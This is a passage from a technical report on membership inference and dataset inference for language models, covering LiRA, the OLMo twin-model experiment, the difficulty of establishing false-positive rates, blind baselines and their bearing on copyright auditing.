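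On CIFAR-10, LiRA with 256 reference models identified 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A simpler method by Watson and colleagues, which only subtracts the average loss of the models trained without the example, identified 1.3%. The advantage almost disappeared on text. When Carlini and colleagues attacked a small GPT-2 model trained for 20 passes over half a million sentences, LiRA identified 1.4% of members and the simpler method 1.1%. This suggests that for text, most of the benefit came from correcting for the difficulty of each example, which both methods do.

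The full attack takes a lot of compute because it requires training new models on each new candidate. An "offline" version uses only models trained without the candidate and measures how unusual the target's score is among their scores. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught at most a fifth fewer members than the full version. Banaei and colleagues point out that the offline version ranks documents exactly as the reference ratio does when it uses only one reference model and assumes the same variance for every document.

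Other methods try to work well with only a few reference models. The best known, RMIA, scores the candidate by how much more probable the target makes it than the reference models do on average. It then scores many other documents the same way and counts how many score lower than the candidate by a set margin. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, replace the count with an average margin. This needs far fewer comparison documents, and they report better results than RMIA on tables, images and text. They acknowledge that LiRA and RMIA perform about equally well with many reference models, but say that RMIA is better with few.

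### LiRA on language models

In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether earlier attacks on language models had failed because they lacked reference models or because there was little to detect. They trained more than 4,000 models with GPT-2's architecture on C4, a public collection of web text. For most attacks they used 128 reference models, half of which had trained on any given document. In the main experiment, each model trained once on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio commonly used to get the best model from a fixed computing budget.

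| Parameters in the target | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

So there was some signal to detect, but the AUC never reached 0.7. More reference models would hardly have helped, since doubling the number trained on each document from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. Hayes and colleagues can't fully explain why the results varied irregularly with model size. When they instead trained models of every size on the same 8.3 million documents, the attack consistently worked better on larger models.

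Current models usually train on much more text per parameter. OLMo 2 1B, which has one billion parameters, trained on four trillion tokens before mid-training, or about 4,000 tokens per parameter. A single document probably leaves a fainter trace in such a model than in Hayes and colleagues' models.

Repeated passes over the data raised the AUC. A 44-million-parameter model that trained twice on half the data had an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.620 for one pass over all of it. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. However, the true-positive rate at very low false-positive rates was lower after later passes than after earlier ones, so the higher AUC would not help a tester who needs a reliable accusation.

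#### Decisions on single documents

Hayes and colleagues also checked whether retraining the target model changes the verdict on a document. They trained a 302-million-parameter target 127 times on the same 500,000 or so documents, keeping the reference models the same and changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the data. The AUC barely varied (0.752, with a standard deviation of 0.007), but many individual verdicts changed from run to run.

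The flip rate is the chance that two of these targets lead to different verdicts on the same document. If the attack flags a document in a share $q$ of runs, the flip rate is about $2q(1-q)$, which is 0 when the runs all agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the verdicts on 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. A further 21% of members had flip rates of at least 0.4, so the attack flagged them in between 28% and 72% of runs. At a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%, 15.4% of correct flags were on documents whose verdicts were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips.

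The order of the data is one likely cause. In a separate experiment with the 140-million-parameter model, documents seen late in training were easier to detect, so a training document that comes early in one run may be missed in that run but detected in another.

Hayes and colleagues reasonably conclude that a correct flag on such a document is partly luck and does not show a reliable inference. The flag is still some evidence, though. Its weight depends on how often the attack flags non-members, and non-members almost never had coin-flip verdicts (0.03% of them did at the 2% setting). The instability weakens negative results more, because a member that goes unflagged in one training run might well have been flagged in another.

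### LiRA under realistic conditions

LiRA's strongest published results come from image classifiers that fit their training data very closely. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, March 2026) re-examined the attack on image and purchase-record classifiers trained as a careful developer would train them. On CIFAR-10, the original training recipe gave a loss 71 times higher on new images than on training images. Standard measures against overfitting reduced that ratio to 1.9 and slightly improved accuracy on new images. The share of members that LiRA caught at a false-positive rate of 0.1% fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. It fell further, to 0.5%, when the classifier started from a model already trained on other images, and this classifier was the most accurate of the three.

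Earlier evaluations had also set the threshold using the target's own labelled members and non-members, which a real attacker would lack. Jebreel and colleagues instead set it on the reference models, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. On the CIFAR-10 classifiers with measures against overfitting, the actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely between targets. Precision averaged 91% if one candidate in ten was a member and 67% if one in a hundred was.

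Repeating the whole attack with new random seeds changed the list of flagged images. On average, about half of the images flagged in either of two runs were flagged in both. Over twelve runs, LiRA flagged 4,833 images at least once but only 367 every time. The overall ranking was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs. These experiments did not include language models, but a language model trained on most of its text only once or twice is probably closer to the well-regularised classifiers than to the overfitted ones.

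### An official training run and its twin

In October 2026, Banaei and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm published their OLMo experiment, which measured how much a test could detect with an almost perfect reference model. The Allen Institute had released OLMo 2 1B as it stood before mid-training, along with the mid-training data and the seed that fixes its order. The KTH team could therefore repeat the stage with the same text in the same order, except that they replaced about 0.2% of the 12.2 million chunks with documents of their own. Their reference model was the one the institute released after mid-training, which was trained from the same seed without those documents. It is the closest anyone has come to a counterfactual model for an official training stage of this size.

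The 7,814 pairs came mainly from arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. Within each pair, the two documents had the same kind of source, similar length and similar difficulty for the model before mid-training, and a coin flip chose which one to insert. To estimate the effect of training on a document, Banaei and colleagues compute the reference ratio $r$ for both members of each pair and average the difference:

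$$\text{effect}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[r(x_i^{\text{inserted}})-r(x_i^{\text{left out}})\right]$$

Comparing with the twin removes most of the effect of each document's own difficulty, and comparing with the partner removes, on average, the improvement from training on other documents of the same kind. In 85.4% of the 4,832 main pairs, the inserted document gained more than its partner.

Banaei and colleagues then compared four situations, which differ in the reference model the tester has. In the first, the tester has none. In the second, the tester has only the published checkpoint from before the stage. In the third, the tester can repeat the official recipe with another seed and use the retrained model as a reference. In the fourth, the tester has the twin, which was available only to the experimenters.

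| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | With standardised scores | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (loss only) | 0.519 | 1.4% | – | – |
| Published checkpoint | 0.603 | 1.3% | 2.0% | 87 |
| Retrained with another seed | 0.745 | 3.7% | 8.1% | 14 |
| Exact counterfactual | 0.767 | 3.8% | 8.8% | 13 |

The retrained model worked almost as well as the twin, so a tester does not need to know the seed. But it was trained on exactly the same data mixture, which an outsider would have to reconstruct, and outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model. The published checkpoint is available to anyone but was not trained on the mid-training data, so its predictions differ from the target's for many reasons besides the candidate.

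#### Why single documents remain hard

One insertion had an average effect of 0.0221 nats per token, but the difference between partners had a standard deviation of 0.0309. Most of this spread did not come from random noise in individual tokens. For long arXiv papers, the first 4,096 tokens gave an AUC of 0.726, and the rest of the paper added only 0.003.

Some of the spread comes from the design of the experiment. Banaei and colleagues inserted thousands of documents at once, which also changed the model's predictions of the documents they left out. These changes had a standard deviation of 0.0286, compared with 0.0075 between two of the institute's own runs with different seeds. A twin that differed from the target by a single document would avoid most of this interference, so the detection rates in the table are not an upper limit. But a real tester's reference model would normally differ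 from the target by much more than one document.

Banaei and colleagues divided each document's average token-level difference by its estimated standard error, because an average over thousands of tokens is more reliable than one over a hundred. This raised the share of members detected from 3.8% to 8.8% at a false-positive rate of 1%, and from 0.19% to 2.94% at a rate of 0.1%. Nearly all the additional detections were long arXiv papers.

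A separate threshold for each type of document made a larger difference. ArXiv non-members had the highest scores because most of the inserted text came from arXiv, so a shared threshold applied the high cutoff they required to every other type. With separate thresholds, the reference ratio caught 16.5% of members, including 52% of Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. Standardising the scores raised the total to 31.4%. These rates depend on only a few non-members near each threshold. A tester would also need suitable non-members of every type.

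Even the better scores identified few documents with confidence. Banaei and colleagues applied a standard procedure that aims to keep non-members to 5% of the documents it flags as members. Using standardised scores and one shared threshold, it flagged about 54 of the 4,832 members when half the candidates were members, and essentially none when 5% or fewer were.

The researchers also found that when they inserted a paper's LaTeX source but scored text extracted from its PDF, they measured only about a third of the effect. A tester with the wrong version of a document could therefore miss most of an already small signal.

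#### Collections and repeated documents

For a collection, the table's last column gives the number of pairs needed to detect training 80% of the time with a 5% chance of a false alarm. A standard approximation gives this number from the ratio of the average effect to its standard deviation, which was 0.71 with the twin:

$$N\approx\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{0.71}\right)^2\approx 12.3$$

The two numbers in the numerator correspond to the 5% and the 80%, and rounding up gives 13 pairs. With standardised scores, seven pairs were enough. In a looser comparison without pairing, the average score of 20 members exceeded that of 20 non-members 99% of the time. Dataset inference is based on pooling scores in this way.

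However, pooling also amplifies differences between the collections that are unrelated to membership. Banaei and colleagues compared groups of 13 arXiv papers with Stack Exchange posts, none of which they had inserted into the training data. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. The model had improved on arXiv papers in general, which a comparison with Stack Exchange posts could not detect.

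Repetition makes a single document easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times, and the average effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies.

| Copies | Average effect (nats per token) | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

With 32 copies the effect was 0.726. The test begins to catch most members somewhere between four and eight copies. This is encouraging for the owner of a widely copied text, but each level from two to 16 copies had only about 100 pairs, so one or two non-members determine each threshold. Precision can also remain poor if few candidates are members. For a paper inserted eight times, it would be 81% if one candidate in 20 were a member and 13% if one in 500 were.

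#### Fading during training and after it

The finished model alone does not show how much a document's effect has faded. Documents inserted early in mid-training had about the same effect on it as those inserted late, roughly 0.018 nats per token. Banaei and colleagues also measured the effect in checkpoints saved every 1,000 updates. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 updates, it peaked at 0.084 nats per token and then fell to 21% of that. For those inserted after update 20,000, it peaked at only 0.022 and fell to 82% of that.

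The two trends cancelled out because the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights, fell steadily to zero over the stage. Early documents changed the model more but were followed by more training that could overwrite their effect. The trends might not cancel out under a different learning rate schedule. The true peaks were higher than these figures, since the first checkpoint after an insertion came about 500 updates later on average.

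Post-training removed little of the average effect. Banaei and colleagues put both the model and its twin through the official supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The effect fell to 70% of its earlier value after fine-tuning, recovered to 90% after preference tuning and ended at 89%. Detection got worse by a larger margin, with the AUC falling from 0.767 to 0.697, although the share of members caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose slightly to 4.7%. The documents with the strongest signal also changed, as the correlation between a pair's effect before and after post-training was only 0.32. A tester whose reference model had not gone through the same post-training would face additional differences unrelated to membership, which this experiment avoided by treating the twin identically.

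These figures all come from one model with a billion parameters, and from its last 50 billion tokens of training before post-training. Banaei and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the four-trillion-token pre-training stage. Most documents would enter a model during that stage, and much more training would follow that could overwrite them. They also placed every inserted document at the start of one of the model's 4,096-token windows, which may have made detection easier. They chose the reference ratio as their main score in advance but added the standardised scores, separate thresholds, collection tests and post-training comparison later, so those later results need repeating on other models.

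## Why the false-positive rate is hard to establish

Banaei and colleagues could count their false positives because they knew which documents had been randomly left out of training. An outsider testing a commercial model has no list of excluded documents, and has to estimate how the model would have scored a document if the developer had not trained on it.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, set this out as a hypothesis test. Suppose the developer has collected a dataset $D$ that contains the document $x$. The developer flips a coin, removes $x$ if it lands heads, and then trains the model $f$. The null hypothesis is that the coin landed heads. The tester computes a score $T(f,x)$ and makes an accusation if it falls in a range $S$ fixed in advance. The false-positive rate is then

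$$\text{FPR}=\Pr_{f\sim\text{Train}(D\setminus\{x\})}\left[T(f,x)\in S\right]$$

Here the document $x$ is fixed, and the probability is over training runs. If the developer trained the model many times without $x$, the false-positive rate would be the share of those models on which the test flags $x$. Researchers can measure this on small models they train themselves. An outsider testing a commercial model doesn't know the rest of the training data or the training recipe, and couldn't afford the training runs even if they did.

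Testers usually run the test on other documents that the model never saw and count the flags. This measures the share of unseen documents that are flagged, not the probability that a particular document would be flagged by a model trained without it. Zhang and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the two differ widely. Suppose that, when a model is trained without $x$, its loss on $x$ is 0 in half of all training runs and 1 in the other half, while its loss on every other unseen document is always 1. A rule that flags any loss below 0.5 would wrongly flag $x$ half the time, yet testing it on a million other unseen documents would produce no false positives. Documents like $x$ may be rare in practice. When Hayes and colleagues retrained one model 127 times, almost no non-members had verdicts that behaved like coin flips.

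Other documents are enough to bound the false-positive rate, without retraining, if the owner picked $x$ at random from $M$ equally likely alternatives before publishing it and the choice affected nothing else in the training data. Real documents rarely meet these conditions. When they hold and the developer didn't train on $x$, the model doesn't depend on which alternative was picked, so the chance that $x$ is among the $k$ with the lowest loss is at most $k/M$. With 1,000 alternatives, $x$ would come first by luck at most one time in a thousand.

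### Non-members from after the cutoff

A model cannot have trained on text written after its developer stopped collecting data, so recent text is the easiest source of non-members. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (Meeus, Jain and colleagues, 2024) used such text to test OpenLLaMA, whose training data is public. The members were books and arXiv papers from that data, and the non-members were books and papers that became available later. A classifier using the model's token probabilities had an AUC of 0.856 on the books and 0.678 on the papers.

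WikiMIA, the benchmark on which several scores appeared to work well earlier in this report, has the same design. It takes members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. The labels are right for most models trained between those dates, but the two groups also describe different events.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate such groups without using any model. On WikiMIA they first extracted the dates from each passage and guessed "member" if the latest one was before 2023. This caught 52.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, while the best published test that queried a model had caught 43.2%. They then trained a classifier on the words in 80% of the passages and tried it on the rest, where it caught 94.7%. They beat the best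 published result on all eight datasets they examined, including these five:

| Dataset | Measure | Best test using a model | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (older books against books from 2023 on) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Members caught at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
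| arXiv, one month against the next | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Meeus and colleagues had tried to prevent the Gutenberg result by using only books first published between 1850 and 1910, so that the language of members and non-members would be similar. But Project Gutenberg had changed the preface it adds to each book. Web links that used to end in ".htm" ended in ".html" in books added later, and the blind classifier could use such details. Without the formatting, it still caught 16.6% of members from the text. On the arXiv papers, Das and colleagues guessed "member" if a paper cited nothing from 2022 or later.

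File conversion can have the same effect. In one part of the OLMo experiment, Banaei and colleagues compared papers extracted from LaTeX source with papers extracted from PDFs. The twin model, which had trained on neither group, separated them with an AUC of 0.84.

The comparison with blind classifiers is a little unfair to the published tests, because the word-based classifiers were trained on labelled examples and scores such as Min-K%++ are not. The published tests may still extract some information about membership from the model, but a high score on these benchmarks is no evidence that they do.

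The same problem affects real accusations. Suppose a publisher sets its threshold so that the test flags 1% of the articles it published after the model's training cutoff, and then runs the test on its older articles. If the older articles are easier for the model to predict, perhaps because it was trained on many other texts about the same events, the test could flag 10% of them even if the developer used none, while the publisher still believed that the false-positive rate was 1%.

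#### Splits made by shuffling

Researchers have since built cleaner comparisons, including OLMo-Detect. CheckMIABench, which Wang and colleagues presented in July 2026, uses training order instead of matching. Pythia's developers shuffled their data before training and published both the order and many intermediate checkpoints. For any checkpoint, the members are the chunks of text already used in training and the non-members are the chunks still to come, so chunks were assigned to the two groups at random by the shuffle. Wang and colleagues chose the checkpoint at update 97,000 of 143,000, shortly before the end of the first pass through the data.

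Blind classifiers had AUCs of 0.490 to 0.505 on this split, as expected. Six published tests, including the loss, zlib, Min-K%, Min-K%++ and ReCaLL, did no better, with AUCs of 0.487 to 0.513 on five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The standard errors were about 0.013, so a signal as weak as the AUC of 0.519 that Banaei and colleagues measured for the loss on documents of equal difficulty would have been too small to detect. OLMo-Detect's results on purpose-built mathematics problems suggest that membership may still be easier to detect on other subsets.

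Wang and colleagues also explain why a developer's own held-out set can be a poor source of non-members. Suppose the developer removes duplicates within the training set, but removes held-out texts only when they match the training set. If a rare document appears twice in the corpus, one copy remains when both land in the training set, but two remain when both land in the held-out set. Some kinds of text therefore become more common among non-members than among members. On some splits of MIMIR, which removes overlaps in this way, a classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.86. Developers can avoid this problem by removing duplicates from the whole corpus before splitting it.

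These splits allow a fair comparison between tests, but they require public training data, and CheckMIABench also requires the training order and checkpoints. No outsider has these for a commercial model. A false-positive rate measured on Pythia also can't be assumed to hold for another model, which may respond differently to the same texts.

### Documents from either side of the cutoff

A tester can reduce the difference in date by comparing documents from just before the cutoff with documents from just after it. For OpenLLaMA, Meeus and colleagues later compared arXiv papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. Even with a one-month gap, Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which came out on 14 March, or "iccvfinalcopy", a string connected with a conference whose deadline was 8 March. Those terms identify non-members.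 Words that identify members, such as "pre-registered", were much weaker clues, but a test based on them alone matched the best test that used the model.

Even if the two months were indistinguishable, the false-positive rate would be valid only for documents from the last weeks before the cutoff, so a newspaper with an archive going back decades could test only one month of it.

The cutoff date is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI has acknowledged its training data may include material from after the official cutoff. If so, some supposed non-members would actually be members, which would raise the threshold and make real members harder to detect.

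A cutoff date also describes only the newest training data. The developer may have copied a newspaper's website a year before the cutoff and not copied it again. All the articles from the last month would then be non-members, and correctly classifying them would provide no evidence about the older articles that the developer did use. Recent articles have also had little time to spread to other sites, so even if the developer used them, the training data probably contained few copies, which the OLMo experiment showed makes detection much harder. Choosing candidates near the cutoff therefore makes the false-positive rate easier to estimate but also selects the documents that are hardest to detect.

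### Unpublished drafts as counterfactuals

Drafts that never left an author's computer may be better non-members. Maini and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the author could compare them with the published version. If a model predicts the published version much better than the drafts, it was presumably trained on the published version. This resembles the ranking test described above, with the drafts as the alternatives.

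Authors don't choose the final version at random, though. It is usually more polished and complete than the drafts, and polished prose may be easier for a model to predict. An author could avoid this problem by writing several equally good versions and choosing the final one at random.

Zhang and colleagues raise an objection that applies even then. Suppose J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name from a list, and "Leo Osborne" had been as likely to come up as "Harry Potter". (Leo and Osborne are about as common in the UK as Harry and Potter.) Years later, a developer collects text from the web and removes every excerpt from the books. The resulting model will almost certainly still predict the real text better than a copy in which Leo Osborne goes to Hogwarts, because it was trained on Wikipedia articles, reviews and fan fiction about Harry Potter. The test would wrongly report that the developer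 had used the books.

The ranking test fails here because the random choice affected other documents in the training data. A correct comparison would require changing the name everywhere on the web, along with everything the books had influenced, and then retraining the model. The same confusion can arise in real disputes. Some authors who sued OpenAI cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books as evidence that it was trained on them, but a model could learn to summarise a book from its Wikipedia page.

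The objection is strongest for famous works. Hardly anyone writes about the minutes of a parish council, by contrast, so publishing one version instead of another would change little else in the training data. The owner would still have to show that nobody had quoted or discussed the text. If the developer had trained on reviews that quoted a book at length, a rule based on overlapping passages might count the quoted parts as members, and the accusation would be partly right.

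### What a good comparison can establish

Zhang and colleagues conclude that membership inference cannot give a third party, such as a judge, reliable evidence that a developer trained a production model on particular data. They expect this to hold for future tests, because even with a better score, no one would know how the model would have behaved if it had not been trained on the document. They still consider the tests useful in experiments where researchers control the training, and they accept planted random strings, watermarks and verbatim extraction as evidence.

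Well-made comparisons do detect training. In the OLMo experiment, the average effect was 40 standard deviations away from what the coin flips alone would have produced. Some individual decisions were also sound. When Banaei and colleagues screened each type of document separately, in pools where half the candidates were members, they flagged 617 members, 593 of them Stack Exchange posts, and only 17 non-members.

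But those decisions depended on documents known to be non-members. A tester without them might have relied on a standard statistical table, which puts the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate at 2.33 standard errors. In the OLMo experiment, 48% of non-members had standardised scores above that threshold, even with a near-perfect reference model, because training on the inserted documents had also changed the tested model's predictions of the ones left out.

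#### Calibrating on matched documents

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, offer a way to bound false positives without retraining. The tester collects $N$ control documents that the developer cannot have used, chosen in the same way as the candidate, and scores all of them with the model. The candidate's p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate}}{N+1}$$

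If the candidate scores higher than all 999 controls, $p$ is 0.001. As in the ranking test, a non-member chosen the same way as the controls is equally likely to take any place among them, so it will come first at most one time in a thousand. The tester needs no reference model and no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. Certifying a false-positive rate of one in ten thousand takes at least 9,999 controls, however high the candidate scores.

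This guarantee is an average over candidates and sets of controls, so a document can still have a false-positive rate of one half, as in the invented case, provided such documents are rare. The guarantee also applies to one candidate at a time, so false positives still add up when a publisher tests a whole archive.

The estimated false-positive rate depends on how well the controls match the candidate, and Cooper and colleagues say that testers can only make "a best effort" at this. In their main experiment, the candidates were Wikipedia passages from January 2021 to December 2023 and the controls were passages from 2024. That gap is much smaller than WikiMIA's six years, but small gaps can still matter, since Das and colleagues could partly separate arXiv papers only a month apart.

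The method doesn't guarantee any false-positive rate for a single named book, because the tester didn't draw the book at random from a population. Cooper and colleagues instead compare the book with a later one by the same author. For example, they compare *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, after removing the later book's quotations from Edgar Allan Poe, which the model had probably seen. This comparison is sensible, but someone has to judge whether the two books are similar enough. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, so a tester would have to compare his Sherlock Holmes books with other authors' mysteries.

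#### Correcting for poor matches

*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem the way medical statisticians treat drug studies. Retraining a model with and without randomly chosen documents is like a randomised trial. Comparing older documents that were in the training data with newer ones that were not is like an observational study in which the patients who took the drug were already younger than those who did not.

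Statisticians correct such studies by weighting, and Even and colleagues do the same. They train a blind classifier, which uses only the text, to estimate the probability $\pi(x)$ that a text $x$ is a member. They then weight each non-member by $\pi(x)/(1-\pi(x))$, so non-members that look like members count for more.

Suppose that 80 of 100 members are in an old style and 20 in a new one, while 20 of 100 non-members are in the old style and 80 in the new one. Suppose also that old-style texts always score 3 and new-style texts always score 2, whether or not the model trained on them. The members average 2.8 and the non-members 2.2, which looks like an effect of training. The weights are 4 for old-style non-members and 0.25 for new-style ones. The weighted average for non-members is then $(20\times4\times3+80\times0.25\times2)/100=2.8$, the same as the average for members.

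The correction worked well in a test where Even and colleagues knew the right answer. They fine-tuned a small Pythia model on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration, and used titles from Donald Trump's second term as non-members. Weighting reduced the AUC from above 0.95 to about 0.6, close to the AUC they got with held-out Biden titles. On a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the correction removed most of the apparent signal on arXiv, GitHub and PubMed Central texts, where members and non-members differed most.

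Weighting works only if some non-members resemble the members. If the classifier assigns a non-member a 99.9% probability of being a member, that text gets a weight of 999 and can determine the result by itself. On WikiMIA, blind classifiers separate the two groups nearly perfectly, so few non-members resemble the members. The method also requires documents known to be members, which are hard to find when the developer keeps its training data secret. It estimates only averages over many documents, because nobody can observe the same model both with and without a given text.

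#### Applying this to a commercial model

These replies show that training leaves a real trace and that researchers can measure error rates when they control the training or have suitable non-members. But Zhang and colleagues are right that an outsider still has no false-positive rate for one particular article and one commercial model. A test result can be useful evidence even without a guaranteed error rate. If a test flags the article but almost none of a thousand similar articles that the developer cannot have used, the accusation becomes more plausible. How much more depends on how similar those articles are, which the developer can dispute and the accuser usually cannot settle.

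Developers could make the false-positive rate much easier to establish by setting aside a random part of their data before training and publishing that part, as Das and colleagues suggest. Some research models already come close to this. The DataComp-LM project trained language models on random subsets of a pool of 240 trillion tokens, so a tester can take non-members from the rest of the pool after applying the same quality filter.

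### Evidence in court

A court may not need a membership test. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US federal court ruled in 2025 that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that the ruling rested on documents and the company's own admissions, and that the court considered no technical analysis of the models. They expect membership tests to matter more when the developer admits nothing, but consider them insufficient on their own. Developers or third parties can also distort their results.

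## Pooling evidence over many documents

An effect of training that is too small to detect in one document can be detectable in the average over many, because averaging reduces the noise. Suppose that training on a document raises its score by $0.1\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of scores among unseen documents. The average of $n$ independent scores has a standard deviation of only $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, but training on all $n$ documents still raises the average by $0.1\sigma$, so the rise relative to the noise grows with $\sqrt{n}$.

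| Documents | Rise in the average, in units of its own standard deviation | Chance of detection with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 6% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 26% |
| 625 | 2.5 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 94% |

The table assumes that the tester knows the exact average score of unseen documents. A tester can detect a larger effect with far fewer documents; 13 pairs were enough in the OLMo experiment.

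The same arithmetic applies to differences unrelated to membership. If the suspected documents were a tenth of $\sigma$ easier to predict than the comparison documents, the last column would give the chance of a false accusation.

### Dataset inference

In 2024 Maini, Jia and colleagues, in *LLM Dataset Inference*, turned this idea into a procedure for language models.

1. The owner supplies a suspect set, which the developer may have used, and a comparison set from the same distribution that the developer cannot have seen, such as unpublished drafts. The tester splits each set into halves A and B.
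2. The tester runs the A halves through the model and computes 52 scores for each text. These include the loss, Min-K%, zlib, and comparisons with altered copies and with small reference models.
3. A linear regression learns to predict 0 for suspect texts and 1 for comparison texts from these scores.
4. The tester applies the learned weights to the B halves, which gives each text one combined score. A one-sided t-test then checks whether the suspect texts average lower than the comparison texts by more than chance would explain.
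5. The tester repeats this with ten random splits and combines the ten p-values.

The regression combines scores because no single score worked on every kind of text. Scores based on altered copies, for example, had an AUC of 0.70 on philosophy papers but 0.32 on medical abstracts. With 52 scores, some combination will always separate the A halves by luck, so the t-test uses only the B halves.

The rule for combining p-values is cautious:

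$$p_{\text{combined}}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{10}(1-p_i)$$

Ten p-values of 0.05 combine to 0.40, and ten of 0.5 combine to 0.999. Unremarkable results therefore give a combined value close to 1, so such a value is not strong evidence that the developer left the data out.

Maini and colleagues tried the procedure on the 20 parts of the Pile, the public dataset used to train the Pythia models, with the Pile's held-out texts for comparison. With 1,000 texts and the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the p-value was below 0.001 for 19 parts and 0.01 for the other. When both sets came from the held-out texts, the p-value was never below 0.58. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the parts.

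Later trials were less successful. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, ran the test on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that they had trained further on five sets of short passages. The test detected two of the five sets at the 5% level. At the 10% level that Maini and colleagues used, it would have detected four, missing only the medical abstracts, which had a p-value of 0.775.

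False positives are a more serious problem. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) applied the test to benchmarks, which often have a training split for developers and a test split for evaluation. They used the training split as the suspect set and the test split as the comparison set. For three sizes of OLMo 2, the test correctly flagged GSM8K's training split. It also flagged the training splits of MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and DROP (questions about paragraphs), which they say OLMo 2 never trained on. A benchmark's two splits may differ in difficulty or in how their makers wrote them, and the test cannot distinguish such differences from the effects of training.

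Even random splitting may not prevent this. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, collected 1,400 posts by one blogger and shuffled them before splitting them. They fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450 posts, then compared two groups of posts not used in the fine-tuning. With five passages from each post, the p-value was 0.002, and with ten or more it was below 0.001. Either result would have led to a false accusation that the model was trained on one of the groups. Passages from one post share its topic and vocabulary, but a t-test treats them as independent evidence. Taking more passages from the same posts can therefore make a chance difference in topics look like near-certain evidence of training.

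### Generating the missing comparison set

Most owners have no suitable unseen texts, so Zhao and colleagues generate them. They cut the suspect documents into sequences of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them, and fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on some of them. They then give this generator the opening of each remaining sequence, and it writes a new ending. The real endings become the suspect set and the generated endings the comparison set, so every real ending has a counterpart that follows the same opening.

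The generator has to imitate the author closely. When Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4 paraphrases instead, a small classifier distinguished real from generated text with an AUC of 0.99, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". The AUC fell to 0.522 with the fine-tuned generator.

That small remaining difference could still cause false positives, so the method measures it. One classifier sees only the text and estimates the probability $c_{\text{text}}$ that an ending is generated. Another also sees the tested model's membership scores and gives a probability $c_{\text{comb}}$. A t-test then asks whether the scores help to tell the endings apart, that is, whether on average

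$$c_{\text{comb}}(\text{generated})-c_{\text{comb}}(\text{real})>c_{\text{text}}(\text{generated})-c_{\text{text}}(\text{real})$$

Suppose the text-only classifier gives generated endings an average score of 0.53 and real ones 0.47, a gap of 0.06. If adding the model's scores widens the gap to 0.11, the extra 0.05 counts as evidence of training. If the gap stays at 0.06, the test finds no evidence of training, even though the two kinds of text differ.

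On the blog posts, the p-value was 0.01 for members and 0.13 for non-members. On 16 parts of the Pile, with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the test gave the correct result every time at the 5% level. But four of the non-member p-values were between 0.06 and 0.09, so a 10% threshold would have produced four false positives.

Zhao and colleagues argue that any advantage of the combined classifier must come from membership, but this is true only if the text-only classifier detects every difference between real and generated endings. Their text-only classifier is a two-layer network trained from scratch on 2,000 short texts, and the tested model's outputs may well reflect awkward phrasing that so small a network misses. They guard against part of this problem. Generated text is usually easier to predict than human writing, so they restrict the combined classifier's weights to keep it from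 treating a low loss as a sign that an ending is generated. An ending that is unusually hard to predict because it is clumsy could still count as evidence of training.

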